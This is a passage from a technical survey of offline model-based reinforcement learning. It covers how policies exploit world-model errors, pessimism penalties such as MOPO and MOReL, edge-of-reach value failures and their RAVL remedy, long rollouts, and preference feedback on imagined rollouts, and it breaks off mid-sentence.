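The paper uses an example small enough to check by hand to show that its limit is exact. State 0 gives a reward of 1 at every step. State 1 gives no reward, and the agent can never leave it. In the real environment, action A always keeps the agent in state 0, while action B moves it to state 1 with probability δ. The learned model swaps the effects of the two actions.

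Always choosing A really earns h, and always choosing B earns h/(1 + (h−1)δ). The model swaps these two values. With δ = 0.01 and a horizon of 11, they are 11 and 11/1.1 = 10. The gap is exactly 1, which is within the tolerance, but at any longer horizon the gap would exceed it. At a horizon of 100, the values are 100 and 100/1.99, or about 50.3, so a planner that uses the model would choose B and lose about half of the available return because of a 1% error. Reducing δ to 1/99² would bring the gap at that horizon down to 1.

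Most errors are less damaging than this one, which affects the only state that matters and does so at every step. The paper also gives two exploitable pairs of three-state models, found by searching through random ones at a horizon of 10. Their largest errors are 0.81 and 0.64, for which the formula allows reversals of up to 8.79 and 8.52. The actual reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, among policies whose action probabilities are the same in every state.

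Even within the safe horizon, the real loss can exceed ε. A reversal counts only if both gaps exceed ε, so a policy could be slightly better in the model but worse by more than ε in reality. Lobel and Parr show that the best policy in the model can fall short of the truly best one by up to 2B, so at the safe horizon for a tolerance of 1, the real loss could be as much as 2.

The safe horizon limits 1/(1−γ), not the number of imagined steps in a rollout, so a safe horizon of 11 does not make 11-step rollouts safe. A designer can always meet this limit by lowering γ, but the guarantee then applies to a version of the task that gives less weight to later rewards.

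### Whether training finds the reversals

The theorem proves that reversed pairs exist, but it doesn't prove that training will move from the better policy to the worse one. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking" and that their definition is arguably too strict. They suggest weighting each reversal by the chance that an optimiser encounters it, but calculating that chance requires a theory of the path that training takes.

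Tests on existing policies show that a model can be quite wrong about returns and still get most rankings right. *WorldGym* (2025) describes a video model that significantly overestimated the performance of robot policies with artificial noise in their actions but still ranked them correctly. Jiang and colleagues tested two policies on each of three tasks in WoVR+, an extension of their WoVR, and found a rank correlation of 0.94 between success rates in a learned model and on a real robot.

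Other learned models do worse. *BWM* (2026) reports results for six of them on the same five policies, and the correlation between the policies' success rates in the learned model and in a physics simulator ranged from 0.48 to 0.99. In *PrimeSim* (2026), one model ranked eight policies in the correct order. Another underestimated the three strongest, whose success rates in the reference simulator were 79%, 82% and 85%, by 12.0, 12.7 and 18.3 points. Its predictions were therefore about 67.0%, 69.3% and 66.7%, which puts the best policy last of the three. That model is exploitable by the ordinal definition, but the policy it ranked highest had a success rate in the reference simulator only three points below the best.

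*World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (Ariq and Ahmad, 2026) explains why a model with large errors can still rank policies correctly. The error in comparing two policies is the difference between the model's errors on each, so any error they share cancels out. The safe-horizon proof leaves out this cancellation and assumes that both errors are as large as possible and have opposite signs.

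They tested the idea on two simulated robots, a running cheetah and a two-legged walker, with 45 policies for each. The rank correlations (Kendall's τ) were 0.962 and 0.800, so the model reversed the order of about 2% of policy pairs for the cheetah and 10% for the walker, if there were no ties. When two policies came from the same training run, the error in comparing them was 67% of their combined individual errors for the cheetah and only 11% for the walker.

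Choosing the top policy was harder than ranking the whole group. When the number of walker policies increased from 8 to 32, the average loss from choosing the one the model ranked highest rose from 4.7% to 8.3% on a normalised scale. This is the same selection effect as with the hundred plans. For the cheetah, the loss was already tiny and fell further.

Ariq and Ahmad then took ten policies per robot and trained each for 500 more steps against the frozen model. Real returns fell by an average of 22.4 for the cheetah and 28.5 for the walker, and 30% of the cheetah comparisons and 20% of the walker comparisons were reversed. One cheetah policy's real return dropped from 328.8 to 150.0 while its imagined return rose from 371.6 to 372.9. On average, however, imagined returns fell by 4.6 for the cheetah and 17.5 for the walker. This fairly short optimisation therefore produced some reversed pairs,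 but it did not systematically raise imagined returns, although the classic account of exploitation predicts that it would. Twenty policies on two tasks are too few to estimate how often reversals happen elsewhere.

### The worst error and the average error

The δ in the formula is the error at the worst state-action pair. In the maze, a model that is right about 43 of the 44 pairs is 98% accurate. But if it predicts with certainty that the robot will pass through the wall at the remaining pair, δ is 1, and the safe horizon for a tolerance of 1 is only 2. If the model had started with 20 other wrong predictions, fixing them would have made it much more accurate on average without extending the safe horizon.

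Bhamidipaty and colleagues report transition accuracies of 94% to 97% after correcting their maze models, but these are averages, and the paper leaves the link between lower error and formal unexploitability to future work. A better average may still reduce exploitation in practice if the corrected transitions are the ones that policies were using. Testing this would require comparing policies, because δ alone is not enough to establish it.

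The theorems also assume a finite number of states and actions, whereas a robot's joint angles vary continuously. The definition of a reversal still makes sense in the continuous case, but total variation becomes a poor measure of model error. If the true next state is a single point and the model predicts a Gaussian around it, the total variation distance between them is 1, even if the Gaussian is very narrow and centred on the true state. A useful guarantee would need a measure that depends on how far the prediction is from the truth.

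Even in a finite environment, a fixed dataset is rarely enough to determine δ, because δ depends on every state-action pair, including those the behaviour policy never visited.

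## Avoiding uncertain regions

Engineers rarely know a model's largest error, but they can estimate where its errors are likely to be large and train the policy to avoid those regions. This is called *pessimism*, and it involves lowering the value of states and actions where the model is uncertain, or not planning through them at all. Ni and colleagues, who argue for dropping pessimism, say that most offline algorithms use some form of it.

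### A penalty on the reward

MOPO, the method that Yu and colleagues proposed in 2020, changes one thing in the standard loop. An imagined transition no longer earns its reward r but

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ·u(s, a)

Here u(s, a) estimates the model's error at that state and action, and λ sets how much reward the policy loses per unit of estimated error.

The penalty comes from an exact formula for how wrong an imagined return is. Let V(s) be the policy's true expected return from state s. When the model predicts the wrong next state, the damage is the difference in V between where the model puts the robot and where the robot would really be:

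G(s, a) = E[V(s′)] under P̂ − E[V(s′)] under P

Adding up this damage along imagined rollouts gives the whole gap between the two returns:

Ĵ(π) − J(π) = γ · E[ Σ γᵗ·G(sₜ, aₜ) ]

G cannot be computed offline, because V depends on the true dynamics. But if V always lies between 0 and some constant c, then G is at most c times the total variation distance between the predicted and true next-state distributions. If u is never smaller than that distance and λ = γc, then a policy's true return is at least as high as its penalised return in the model.

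In the maze, the agent can receive only a single reward of 1, so c = 1 and λ = 0.9. The route through the wall has an imagined return of 0.81. Its second move passes through the wall, where the prediction is completely wrong and u should be 1. The penalty for that move, discounted by one step, is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which reduces the penalised return to 0, the policy's actual return. The route around the wall uses only recorded transitions, so its return stays at 0.53.

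Yu and colleagues also prove that the return of MOPO's policy is at least the return of any other policy π minus 2λ times the discounted total of u along π's imagined rollouts. This total should be small for the behaviour policy, since the model was fitted to data from that policy. MOPO should therefore do about as well as the behaviour policy or better.

All this assumes that u never underestimates the error, but no such u is available in practice. Yu and colleagues use the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts for the next step. This estimates noise in the outcome, although later accounts, such as *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, usually describe u as the disagreement between networks. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate has no theoretical guarantee, and they set λ by hand.

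MOPO still worked well on the two tasks that the behaviour policy had not attempted. The penalty raised the average return on the jumping task from 2,971 to 4,017. On the angled run, it raised the average from 14 to 2,531, which is higher than the return of the best recorded episode. The penalty also helped on 11 of 12 D4RL datasets. On the twelfth, which mixes expert and mediocre hopping, MOPO scored 23.7 and the version without the penalty scored 56.0, while *behaviour cloning*, which imitates the recorded actions, scored 111.9.

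### Stopping, lowering values and worst-case models

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) instead divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. A pair is known if the model's error there is guaranteed to be at most α. In the modified model, any unknown pair leads to an extra state called HALT, which the robot can never leave and where it receives a reward of −κ at every step. A MOPO policy can take a few risky steps and return to familiar states, as Yu and colleagues point out, but a MOReL rollout ends at the first unknown pair.

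Because MOReL avoids unknown state-action pairs, its policy can fall short of the best policy in the real environment if that policy passes through them. Under the guarantee, the shortfall can be larger the sooner the best policy would reach such a pair. More recordings from the same behaviour policy shrink the other error terms in the bound, but not the term for this shortfall. Model errors in the known region enter the bound just as they do in Janner and colleagues' guarantee for full-length rollouts, so MOReL's guarantee is equally weak over long horizons.

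According to *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the practical version of MOReL labels a state-action pair unknown when the predictions of any two ensemble members differ by more than a threshold. The idea remains in use. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cuts off unreliable rollouts, which amounts to planning with a HALT state worth zero. *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses ensemble disagreement to discard unreliable imagined rollouts, but its agent also explores the environment, so it does not learn purely offline.

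Other methods avoid estimating uncertainty at all. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, argue that such estimates are unreliable for deep networks, and they add a term to the value function's training loss:

β · ( average Q over imagined pairs − average Q over recorded pairs )

Minimising this term lowers the value of state-action pairs that the policy visits in the model and raises the value of recorded ones. The move through the maze wall appears in imagined rollouts but never in the recordings, so its value falls even if every network in an ensemble predicts success. A real shortcut that the operator never tried would also lose value.

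*RAMBO-RL* (2022) alters the model itself during training, changing its transitions adversarially so that the current policy does badly. Ni and colleagues give the general form of such methods:

max over π, min over m of J(π, m)

where m ranges over the models that agree with the recorded data. In the maze, an adversary of this kind could put walls anywhere except across the operator's route. The best reply is to follow that route and collect 0.53.

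### The price of pessimism

The planner with a hundred plans shows what a penalty buys and what it costs. Let u be the exact standard deviation of each plan's error, which is better information than any real method has. With λ = 1, each well-covered plan loses 0.5, and the best of them typically scores about 10.7. Each poorly covered plan loses 5, so it needs an error above 5.7, or 1.15 standard deviations, to win. One plan manages that 12.5% of the time, and at least one of the five manages it with probability

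1 − 0.875⁵ ≈ 0.49

With λ = 2, the required error is 2.05 standard deviations, and a poorly covered plan wins about one time in ten.

Suppose one of the five poorly covered plans is truly worth 15, while everything else is still worth 10. At λ = 2, the penalty lowers its average score to 15 − 10 = 5, and it needs to beat about 10.2 to be chosen. The planner therefore picks this plan, the best on the list, only about 14% of the time.

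| λ | Chance of choosing a poorly covered plan, if all are worth 10 | Chance of choosing the plan worth 15, if there is one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 48% |
| 1 | 49% | 37% |
| 2 | 10% | 14% |
| 3 | 1% | 3% |

Whether the penalty helps depends on how good unfamiliar plans usually are. If all five unfamiliar plans have a true value of 5, setting λ = 2 raises the average true value of the chosen plan from 7.9 to almost 10. If four have a true value of 10 and one has a true value of 15, the same penalty lowers the average from 12.4 to 10.7. The recordings contain little evidence about which case applies, because they don't cover these plans.

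### How the early methods have held up

In practice, researchers often choose λ by trying several values in the real environment and reporting the best result. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) object in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* that this is a hidden form of online learning, and that the amount of it varies widely between papers.

One study retested ten algorithms in the same way. It trained 20 policies with each algorithm, using settings drawn at random from a fixed range. It then repeatedly took eight of these policies and simulated a designer with a limited number of real episodes to find the best one. Three of the nine datasets involved running or hopping, and the other six involved a robot hand manipulating a pen, a kitchen, or one of two mazes. On those six, MOPO, MOReL and COMBO never ranked above sixth and never beat behaviour cloning, however many trial episodes the designer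 had. The comparison did not include RAMBO.

These results are poor for methods meant to improve on the recordings, but pessimism may not be the main cause. Jackson and colleagues also kept MOPO's world model but trained the policy with ReBRAC instead, a model-free method that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. This combination beat all three older model-based methods on six of the nine datasets and tied with MOPO on the other three.

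The early methods look better on locomotion, the kind of task they were developed on. MOPO's average over the 12 D4RL locomotion datasets was 36.7 when first published. In the comparison Ni and colleagues give, which uses newer versions of the datasets, MOPO averages 70.3, RAMBO 68.9 and COMBO 66.8. VIPO, the best recent pessimistic method in that comparison, reaches 83.6. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines MOPO's penalty with PPO, a widely used policy-training algorithm, to train real robots offline.

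### What an ensemble can miss

Disagreement within an ensemble doesn't reveal an error that all its members share. If every network predicts that the robot can pass through the wall, their disagreement is close to zero, so MOPO subtracts almost nothing from the route's imagined return of 0.81 and chooses that route.

Errors that the networks only partly share also weaken the penalty. In the earlier case where all hundred plans are worth 10, suppose each poorly covered prediction combines an error common to all the networks, with a standard deviation of 4, and an error specific to each network, with a standard deviation of 3. The total standard deviation is still 5, since 16 + 9 = 25, but the networks' spread reflects only the second error. Suppose the errors for well-covered plans split in the same proportions. At λ = 2, a planner that uses one network's predictions and the ensemble's spread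 now picks a poorly covered plan about 38% of the time instead of 10%.

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how bad the problem is in practice for six uncertainty estimates. In the first test, they trained models on one D4RL dataset and measured the errors on others. In the second, which is closer to exploitation, they trained policies with no penalty, picked the five whose returns the model overestimated most, and replayed those policies' imagined steps in the true simulator.

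The best overall estimate was the *ensemble standard deviation*, which combines the networks' disagreement with the noise they predict. On Hopper, its rank correlation with the true error was 0.79 in both tests. On HalfCheetah, it fell from 0.82 on the other datasets to 0.61 on the exploited rollouts, where a penalty matters most. The estimates that MOPO and MOReL use fell to 0.58 on those rollouts. Two other estimates, borrowed from different kinds of systems, had almost no correlation with the error on HalfCheetah.

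Lu and colleagues also tested how well each uncertainty estimate identifies the largest errors. Given one step from the worst 1% and one from the rest, the ensemble standard deviation was higher for the bad step about 93% of the time. But because bad steps are rare, only about a quarter of the flagged steps were among the worst 1%, averaged over possible thresholds. The estimates were worse at detecting how far a step was from the recorded data, and were sometimes low for distant steps. That can be an advantage, since a model may predict correctly far from its data.

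Much of MOPO's early weakness came from its settings. Lu and colleagues searched over the type of penalty, λ, the rollout length and the number of networks, separately for each dataset. This raised the average score from 34.2, in their own rerun of MOPO, to 65.2. Many of the best settings used rollouts of 37 to 47 steps, while the original used at most 5. Even among the datasets for which the search selected the ensemble standard deviation as the penalty, the best λ ranged from about 1 to 37. A single automatic rule for setting λ, used with 20-step rollouts on every dataset, averaged 49.0, which was better than the rerun but well below the per-dataset search.

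### Uncertainty and danger

A penalty can also fail because the model's uncertainty is largely unrelated to what the designer wants to avoid. *Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) studied safe control, where an agent plans with a learned model and has to avoid collisions. The planner used *model predictive control*, which looks a few steps ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. Planning performance was statistically equivalent across four world-model designs, although their prediction errors differed by a factor of two. Adding uncertainty penalties raised the collision rate from 26% to 34%.

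The correlation between model uncertainty and the risk of a collision was below 0.15. A model's predictions can be nearly certain when a robot is about to hit a wall, but uncertain when it slides across empty floor. An uncertainty penalty can then favor paths near the wall. When Wang replaced this penalty with signals tied directly to collision risk, the collision rate fell to between 1% and 14%, with no retraining of the model or planner. These signals were the distance to the nearest obstacle, the time left before a collision, and a predictor trained on earlier collisions.

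With 200 episodes in each condition, the rise from 26% to 34% is a little under two standard errors, so chance could explain it. The fall to 14% or less is much harder to explain by chance. Neither result concerns policies trained offline, and MOPO's u was never meant to measure physical danger. But MOPO has a similar mismatch. Its derivation starts from G, the damage an error does to the return, and then replaces G with a bound based on the size of the error. If the model confuses two states of equal value, G is zero, but MOPO still penalizes the policy.

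### Planning for the average model

The strictest pessimistic methods maximise return under the worst model that fits the data. Bayesian methods instead give each plausible model a probability and maximise the average return, weighted by those probabilities. Ni and colleagues combine this with a policy that bases its choices on what has happened so far in the episode, so it can try an action whose outcome is uncertain and change course if the action fails.

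Suppose the maze robot doesn't know whether the wall is solid. It can move right once and push. If the way is open, it reaches G on the third move for a return of 0.81. If the wall is solid, it can go down from there and around, arriving on the eighth move instead of the seventh, for a return of 0.48. The safe route gives 0.53, so pushing pays on average if the chance of an opening exceeds

(0.53 − 0.48) / (0.81 − 0.48) ≈ 0.16

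A strictly pessimistic robot never pushes, whatever the odds. The Bayesian robot uses one move to get the observation missing from the recordings. Ni and colleagues found the same contrast in their example with two slot machines. The Bayesian agent did clearly better than the cautious one when the untried machine was the better one, and slightly worse when it was the worse one, because it used some plays to find out.

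This approach also needs a diverse ensemble. If all the networks predict an opening, the policy never trains in a model where the push fails, so training gives it no incentive to turn back. Ni and colleagues use 100 networks. Reducing the ensemble to five lowered their average score on the D4RL locomotion datasets from 80.1 to 65.9.

Without a penalty, something else has to keep value estimates from growing too large, and they use long rollouts for this. The estimated worth of an action after H imagined steps is

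r₀ + γ·r₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹·r_{H−1} + γᴴ·Q(last state, next action)

The Q-value at the end of a model rollout comes from the value function, which tends to overestimate actions missing from the data. With γ = 0.99, discounting reduces this Q-value to 95% of its original size after 5 steps and to 8% after 256. A long rollout therefore relies mostly on the model's predicted rewards, which helps only if those rewards are more accurate than the value estimate.

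To keep rollouts accurate, Ni and colleagues end them when ensemble disagreement exceeds the highest level in the dataset. They also normalise the network's internal signals, which limits how far the predicted state can move in one step. The policy receives no penalty for reaching the disagreement limit. When a rollout ends this way, the value function estimates the rest of the return. Stricter limits made the results worse. With the cutoff at the 90th percentile of disagreement in the dataset, the average locomotion score dropped to 22.5, and the value estimates were far above the real returns.

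The method holds its own against pessimism on some kinds of data but not others:

| Benchmark | Ni and colleagues' method | Best pessimistic model-based method in their comparison |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit (robot hand) | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze | 28.8 | 64.9 |

It had the best average score on 7 of 33 datasets, by a statistically significant margin on three of them. It ranked among the best methods on 5 of 7 datasets of middling quality with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 datasets with narrow coverage. This is a serious limitation because a careful operator who always takes the same route produces narrow data.

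Restoring a penalty did not reliably improve scores. On the locomotion datasets, a small penalty left the average almost unchanged, and a large one cut it from 80.1 to 57.4. The right amount of pessimism also varied greatly between datasets. A penalty raised the score on the medium Hopper data from 54.2 to 105.8, while even the smallest one tested cut the average on four AntMaze tasks from 43.2 to 5.0. Ni and colleagues recommend their method where it is acceptable for the agent to adapt after deployment, and suggest restoring penalties in safety-critical settings. They also chose two other settings for each dataset by running policies in the true environment, so their scores do not measure how well a designer would have done with only the recorded data.

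## Failures that remain when the model is perfect

Training in a model can fail even when the model is perfect. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) replaced the learned model with the true simulator and left the rest of the training procedure unchanged. On five of nine D4RL datasets, the score fell by 84% to 95%. If model error were the only problem, the true simulator should have given the best results without any penalty.

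The experiment started from MOBILE, the strongest penalised method in the comparison. MOBILE's penalty depends on how much the ensemble members disagree about the Bellman update, so it is zero when the dynamics are known exactly. MOPO's penalty measures predicted noise, which is also zero because these simulators are deterministic. Without penalties, the methods all become the same procedure, which trains on short rollouts. Each score below is an average over six training runs, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The "mixed" data come from the whole training history of a half-trained policy.

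| Dataset | Learned model, with penalty | True dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 74.6 | 72.2 |
| HalfCheetah mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 |
| Hopper medium | 106.6 | 17.2 |
| Hopper mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d medium | 87.7 | 7.2 |
| Walker2d mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 |

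The average score fell from 96.7 to 38.5. Sims and colleagues call this complete failure, which is accurate for Walker2d but not for HalfCheetah, where two of the three scores barely changed. Their conclusion that every method with an uncertainty penalty would fail in the same way is too broad. The failure depends on short rollouts, and Ni and colleagues point out that MOReL can plan for up to 500 steps.

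With the true dynamics, every policy's imagined return equals its real return, so the model cannot reverse the ranking of any two policies. The error behind this failure must therefore be in the value function, which means the failure is not model exploitation in the formal sense.

### A value that training never corrects

A chain of four states is enough to show how this happens.

```
A  –  B  –  C  –  D
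```

The robot can move left or right, and pushing against either end leaves it in place. It gets a reward of 1 for every step that ends in A and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.9, the best policy is to go to A and stay there, which is worth 10 from A or B, 9 from C and 8.1 from D. In the recordings, the robot moves only between A and B. The model of the chain is perfect, and each imagined rollout starts from A or B and lasts two steps.

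A rollout can reach C on its first step and try either action from there on its second. It can reach D only on its second step, by going from B to C to D, and then it ends. The training data therefore contain the transition from C to D but no transition that starts in D. The Bellman update for moving right from C is

Q(C, right) ← 0 + 0.9 · max over a of Q(D, a)

This update uses the value of D, but no update ever changes that value directly. Suppose the untrained network happens to output 20 for pushing right in D, an action that really earns nothing. Moving right from C then appears to be worth 18, which is more than the 9 available from going left. The excess spreads back along the chain:

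| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8.1 |
| Learned value | 14.6 | 16.2 | 18 | 20 |

The learned policy goes right from every state and pushes against the end of the chain forever, for a return of 0. More two-step rollouts would not help, because none of them could include an action taken in D. If the network had output 2 instead of 20, the robot would have turned left at C and the error would have done no harm. Maximisation picks out the overestimates here, as it did with the hundred plans.

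In a table, the error stops growing once it has spread, but in a neural network it can keep growing, because raising the output for C also tends to raise the output for the similar state D. Suppose the network's value for D stays 25% above its value for C. Each update then multiplies the value of C by 0.9 × 1.25 = 1.125, and 100 updates increase it about 130,000-fold.

Sims and colleagues call D an *edge-of-reach* state. With deterministic dynamics, rollouts of length k and a given distribution of starting states, a state is edge-of-reach if some policy can reach it at step k but none can reach it earlier. Their formula counts earlier steps from step 1, but step 0 must also count, because training updates the values of starting states. For random dynamics, they treat a state as unreachable at a given step if the probability of reaching it then is below some small threshold.

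Model-free offline methods have the same problem with actions missing from the dataset. A model avoids this problem in states reached early in a rollout, because the policy can try any action there, but the problem recurs in the states where rollouts end.

### Evidence about the cause

Even in a learned model, value estimates on the Walker2d medium-expert data grew beyond 10¹⁰ without a penalty. With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100, so false rewards would have to be around 10⁸ per step to explain such values. The rewards the policy collected in the model averaged 3.96, the same as under the true dynamics. Sims and colleagues checked two other datasets, where the average rewards were 4.89 and 2.37, slightly below those under the true dynamics.

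This rules out absurd rewards as the cause in these runs, although Clark and colleagues did find some in their HalfCheetah experiments. Model error could still be the cause if a wrong prediction put the robot in an impossible state with an ordinary reward but an untrained value. The true-dynamics experiment is better evidence on that point, because the values failed there without any wrong predictions.

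The most direct test used a toy problem with an agent moving around a plane. Sims and colleagues gave the agent the true dynamics. Each rollout started inside a small square and lasted 10 steps, compared with 30 for a full episode. Returns improved for about 25 epochs (rounds of training), after which the policy began heading for places and choosing actions it had never tried. After about 160 epochs it was reaching edge-of-reach states, and its performance collapsed. The final policy headed for an arbitrary point at the edge, regardless of the rewards.

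They then repeated the training but inserted the correct values at edge-of-reach states only. This changed the values of 0.4% of the states that came up in training, and it completely solved the problem. The experiment shows that a few uncorrected values can ruin a policy. The fix isn't usable in practice because it requires knowing the true values. The test problem was also two-dimensional, which makes it much simpler than controlling a walking robot. For D4RL, the evidence that edge-of-reach states are the main problem is strong but less direct.

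The diagnosis also suggests a different reason why uncertainty penalties work. Models tend to be more uncertain far from the recorded states, which is also where short rollouts tend to end, so a penalty for uncertainty may keep the policy away from untrained values by accident. Sims and colleagues measured the correlation between MOPO's penalty and the spread of predictions in an ensemble of value functions, and found values of 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 on three datasets. These correlations are consistent with an accidental benefit but too low to show that it accounts for most of the penalty's effect.

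### Pessimism about values

Their remedy, Reach-Aware Value Learning (RAVL), drops the penalty on uncertain dynamics and trains several value functions instead of the usual two. Each one learns from the lowest estimate of what comes next:

Qⁿ(s, a) ← r + γ · min over i of Qⁱ(s′, π(s′))

The value functions should give similar estimates at states that training updates often, so taking the minimum changes little there. At an edge-of-reach state, no updates bring their estimates together. If three value functions give 20, 9 and 4 for pushing right in D, the update uses 4, so moving right from C is worth only 3.6 and the robot turns left. An extra term in the training loss encourages the value functions to differ. The method still fails if they all overestimate. With estimates of 20, 15 and 12, moving right would be worth 10.8 and the robot would still go to D.

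RAVL used 10 value functions on every dataset except one, where it used 30. Over the nine datasets in the table, it averaged 93.8 with the learned model, slightly below MOBILE's 96.7. With the true dynamics, it averaged 96.0, and its lowest score was 76.4.

The comparison under the true dynamics favours RAVL in one respect, because Sims and colleagues retuned the weight of RAVL's extra term for those runs. On six of the nine datasets, the new weight differed from the old one by a factor of 10 or more. MOBILE could not be retuned in the same way, because its penalty was zero whatever the weight. The results therefore show that RAVL can work with a perfect model, but they don't show that a designer could improve the model without retuning RAVL.

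Uncertainty penalties can still be useful with RAVL. On a benchmark where the robot's input is camera images, Sims and colleagues kept the penalty because it improved performance. RAVL averaged 37.6 on that benchmark and the method it was built on averaged 35.5, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs. Sims and colleagues acknowledge that models for the main offline benchmarks are very accurate, so edge-of-reach states may matter less where prediction is harder.

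### Longer rollouts

Later work has mostly tried to move the edge further away or remove it. In the chain, three-step rollouts would be enough, because a robot that reached D on its second step could then try an action there. In a larger environment, adding a step only creates a new edge unless the rollouts already cover everything the policy can reach.

Ni and colleagues accept the diagnosis, extend its error analysis to their Bayesian method, and rely on long rollouts to give the untrained values less weight. Their poor results with stricter uncertainty limits also support the diagnosis. A stricter limit ends rollouts earlier but keeps only the predictions the ensemble agrees on most, so scores should have improved if model error were the main problem. Instead, scores dropped to 5 or less on 16 datasets with the strictest limit.

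*ADM-v2* (Lin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) runs rollouts for the full length of an episode, which is 1,000 steps in the D4RL running and hopping tasks. Its model takes a state and a sequence of up to m actions and directly predicts the state after the last action. With m = 8, for example, it would use a predicted state as input about 125 times in an episode, compared with about 1,000 times for a model that predicts one step at a time.

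The direct prediction can be less accurate than a single step and still give a better guarantee. Lin and colleagues prove that their bound on the return is tighter than the one for single-step models as long as the largest error of a direct prediction is below

(1 − γᵐ)/(1 − γ)

times the single-step error. At γ = 0.99 and m = 8, this factor is about 7.7. They report the best results so far for full-length rollouts on D4RL and NeoRL, while other dynamics models got worse at that length because their errors accumulated.

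ADM-v2 still penalises uncertainty. Ni and colleagues note that its long rollouts helped most with strong penalties, and that very long ones could reduce performance when the penalty was light. Full-length rollouts avoid the untrained states that truncation creates, but model errors build up over many more steps, so the penalty is again needed for its original purpose of limiting the effect of those errors.

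The model can also make fewer predictions by treating several actions as one unit. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) takes this approach and reports rollouts of more than 100 steps and strong results on long robotic manipulation tasks, using datasets on the scale of 100 million transitions.

### What this means for repairing a model

Bhamidipaty and colleagues report that training a world model on preferences reduced both its prediction error and its epistemic uncertainty in regions vulnerable to exploitation. Both changes improve the model. But if the policy then trains on short rollouts with an uncertainty penalty, the lower uncertainty shrinks that penalty, which may have been keeping the policy away from edge-of-reach states.

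In the chain, suppose the model is initially uncertain about the move from C to D, and the penalty for that move is 10. Moving right from C then appears to be worth 18 − 10 = 8, less than the 9 for going left, so the robot turns back and stays at A. Now suppose a repair makes the model more certain, which lowers the penalty to 1. Moving right now appears to be worth 17, so the robot goes to D. Its real return from A drops from 10 to 0, although the model has only improved. Any penalty below about 5.6 makes the robot leave A, so a partial repair can cause the same loss.

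This is an inference from separate results, because Sims and colleagues replaced the model with the true dynamics instead of repairing it with preferences. In their closest test of gradual improvement, they blended the learned model's predictions with the true outcomes on the Walker2d medium-expert data. MOPO's score fell as the share of true outcomes increased, even though they tried five penalty strengths. That test covered one dataset with four training runs.

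The problem does not arise if training updates the value of every state that the policy can reach. This is possible in a small maze, where value iteration can sweep through all 44 state-action pairs in the learned model. Full-length rollouts also avoid the problem, and long ones reduce it. It should matter less with RAVL, or with any other method that stays pessimistic about values after the model's uncertainty disappears. Repairing the model also does not weaken the penalty if the designer keeps computing it from the old ensemble, but the policy would then keep avoiding regions where the model is now right. If the original model was bad enough, correcting it could still help more than the smaller penalty hurts.

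A designer can look for the fault by running the trained policy in the repaired model for a whole episode, without using the real environment. In the chain, the value function predicts a high return from A, but the full rollout earns nothing. With model exploitation, the full rollout would also earn a high return, because the false reward or transition is in the model.

Comparing imagined rollouts for realism cannot correct this fault, because every step on the way to D is accurate. A reward model trained on people's judgements of which rollout does the task better would not correct it either, because the robot's reward function is already right and the value of D would remain untrained.

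## Human feedback that leaves the learned model unchanged

A person comparing two imagined rollouts can judge which one does the task better or which one is more realistic. Bhamidipaty and colleagues show why the difference matters with two paths in their maze, one that takes three steps through the wall and one that takes seven steps around it. A person judging the task may well prefer the three-step rollout because it is faster, while a person judging realism would prefer the seven-step one because the wall is solid.

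A task preference can therefore reward the model's error. Reward models often score a state and an action, so a preference for the shortcut raises the score of every move in it, including the push against the wall. Suppose that push ends up with a learned reward of 0.1. In the real maze, the robot stays where it is and collects the 0.1 again at every step. Under the learned reward, walking up to the wall and pushing forever is worth

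0.9 × 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.9

which is more than the 0.53 for going around. Even a real trial would then look like a success if the designer measured it with the learned reward.

People may not take the task question so literally. Someone who knows that the robot can't pass through walls might reject the shortcut as useless, and the reward model would then learn to penalise the push. That would help, but it depends on how each person reads the question.

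Realism preferences avoid this ambiguity but contain no information about the goal. The seven-move route and the 11-move zigzag are equally realistic, so comparing their realism gives a tie, even though the seven-move route is better at the task. A designer without a reward function still needs task preferences or some other source of reward.

### Learning a reward from imagined rollouts

In several methods, people answer the task question about rollouts from a learned model. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues published an early one, ReQueST, in 2020. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) describes how ReQueST fits a dynamics model to recordings without rewards, then searches that model for rollouts whose labels would be most informative. A person labels them, the reward model trains on the labels, and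 the search starts again. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues applied the same general approach to 3D environments in 2022.

The search is slow. When Kazantzidis and colleagues reimplemented ReQueST for a car-racing game, each 50-step rollout took over three minutes to generate, and the person had to wait about four hours for the 75 rollouts used for one of the best models. The person labelled individual frames as good, unsafe or neutral, and could skip a frame if the model had hallucinated part of it.

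*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) replaced such labels with comparisons and generated the rollouts as a by-product of ordinary model-based training. Its method needed far fewer environment interactions than model-free preference learning, but was not purely offline.

Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, moved the whole procedure offline. Their method, Sim-OPRL, works as follows:

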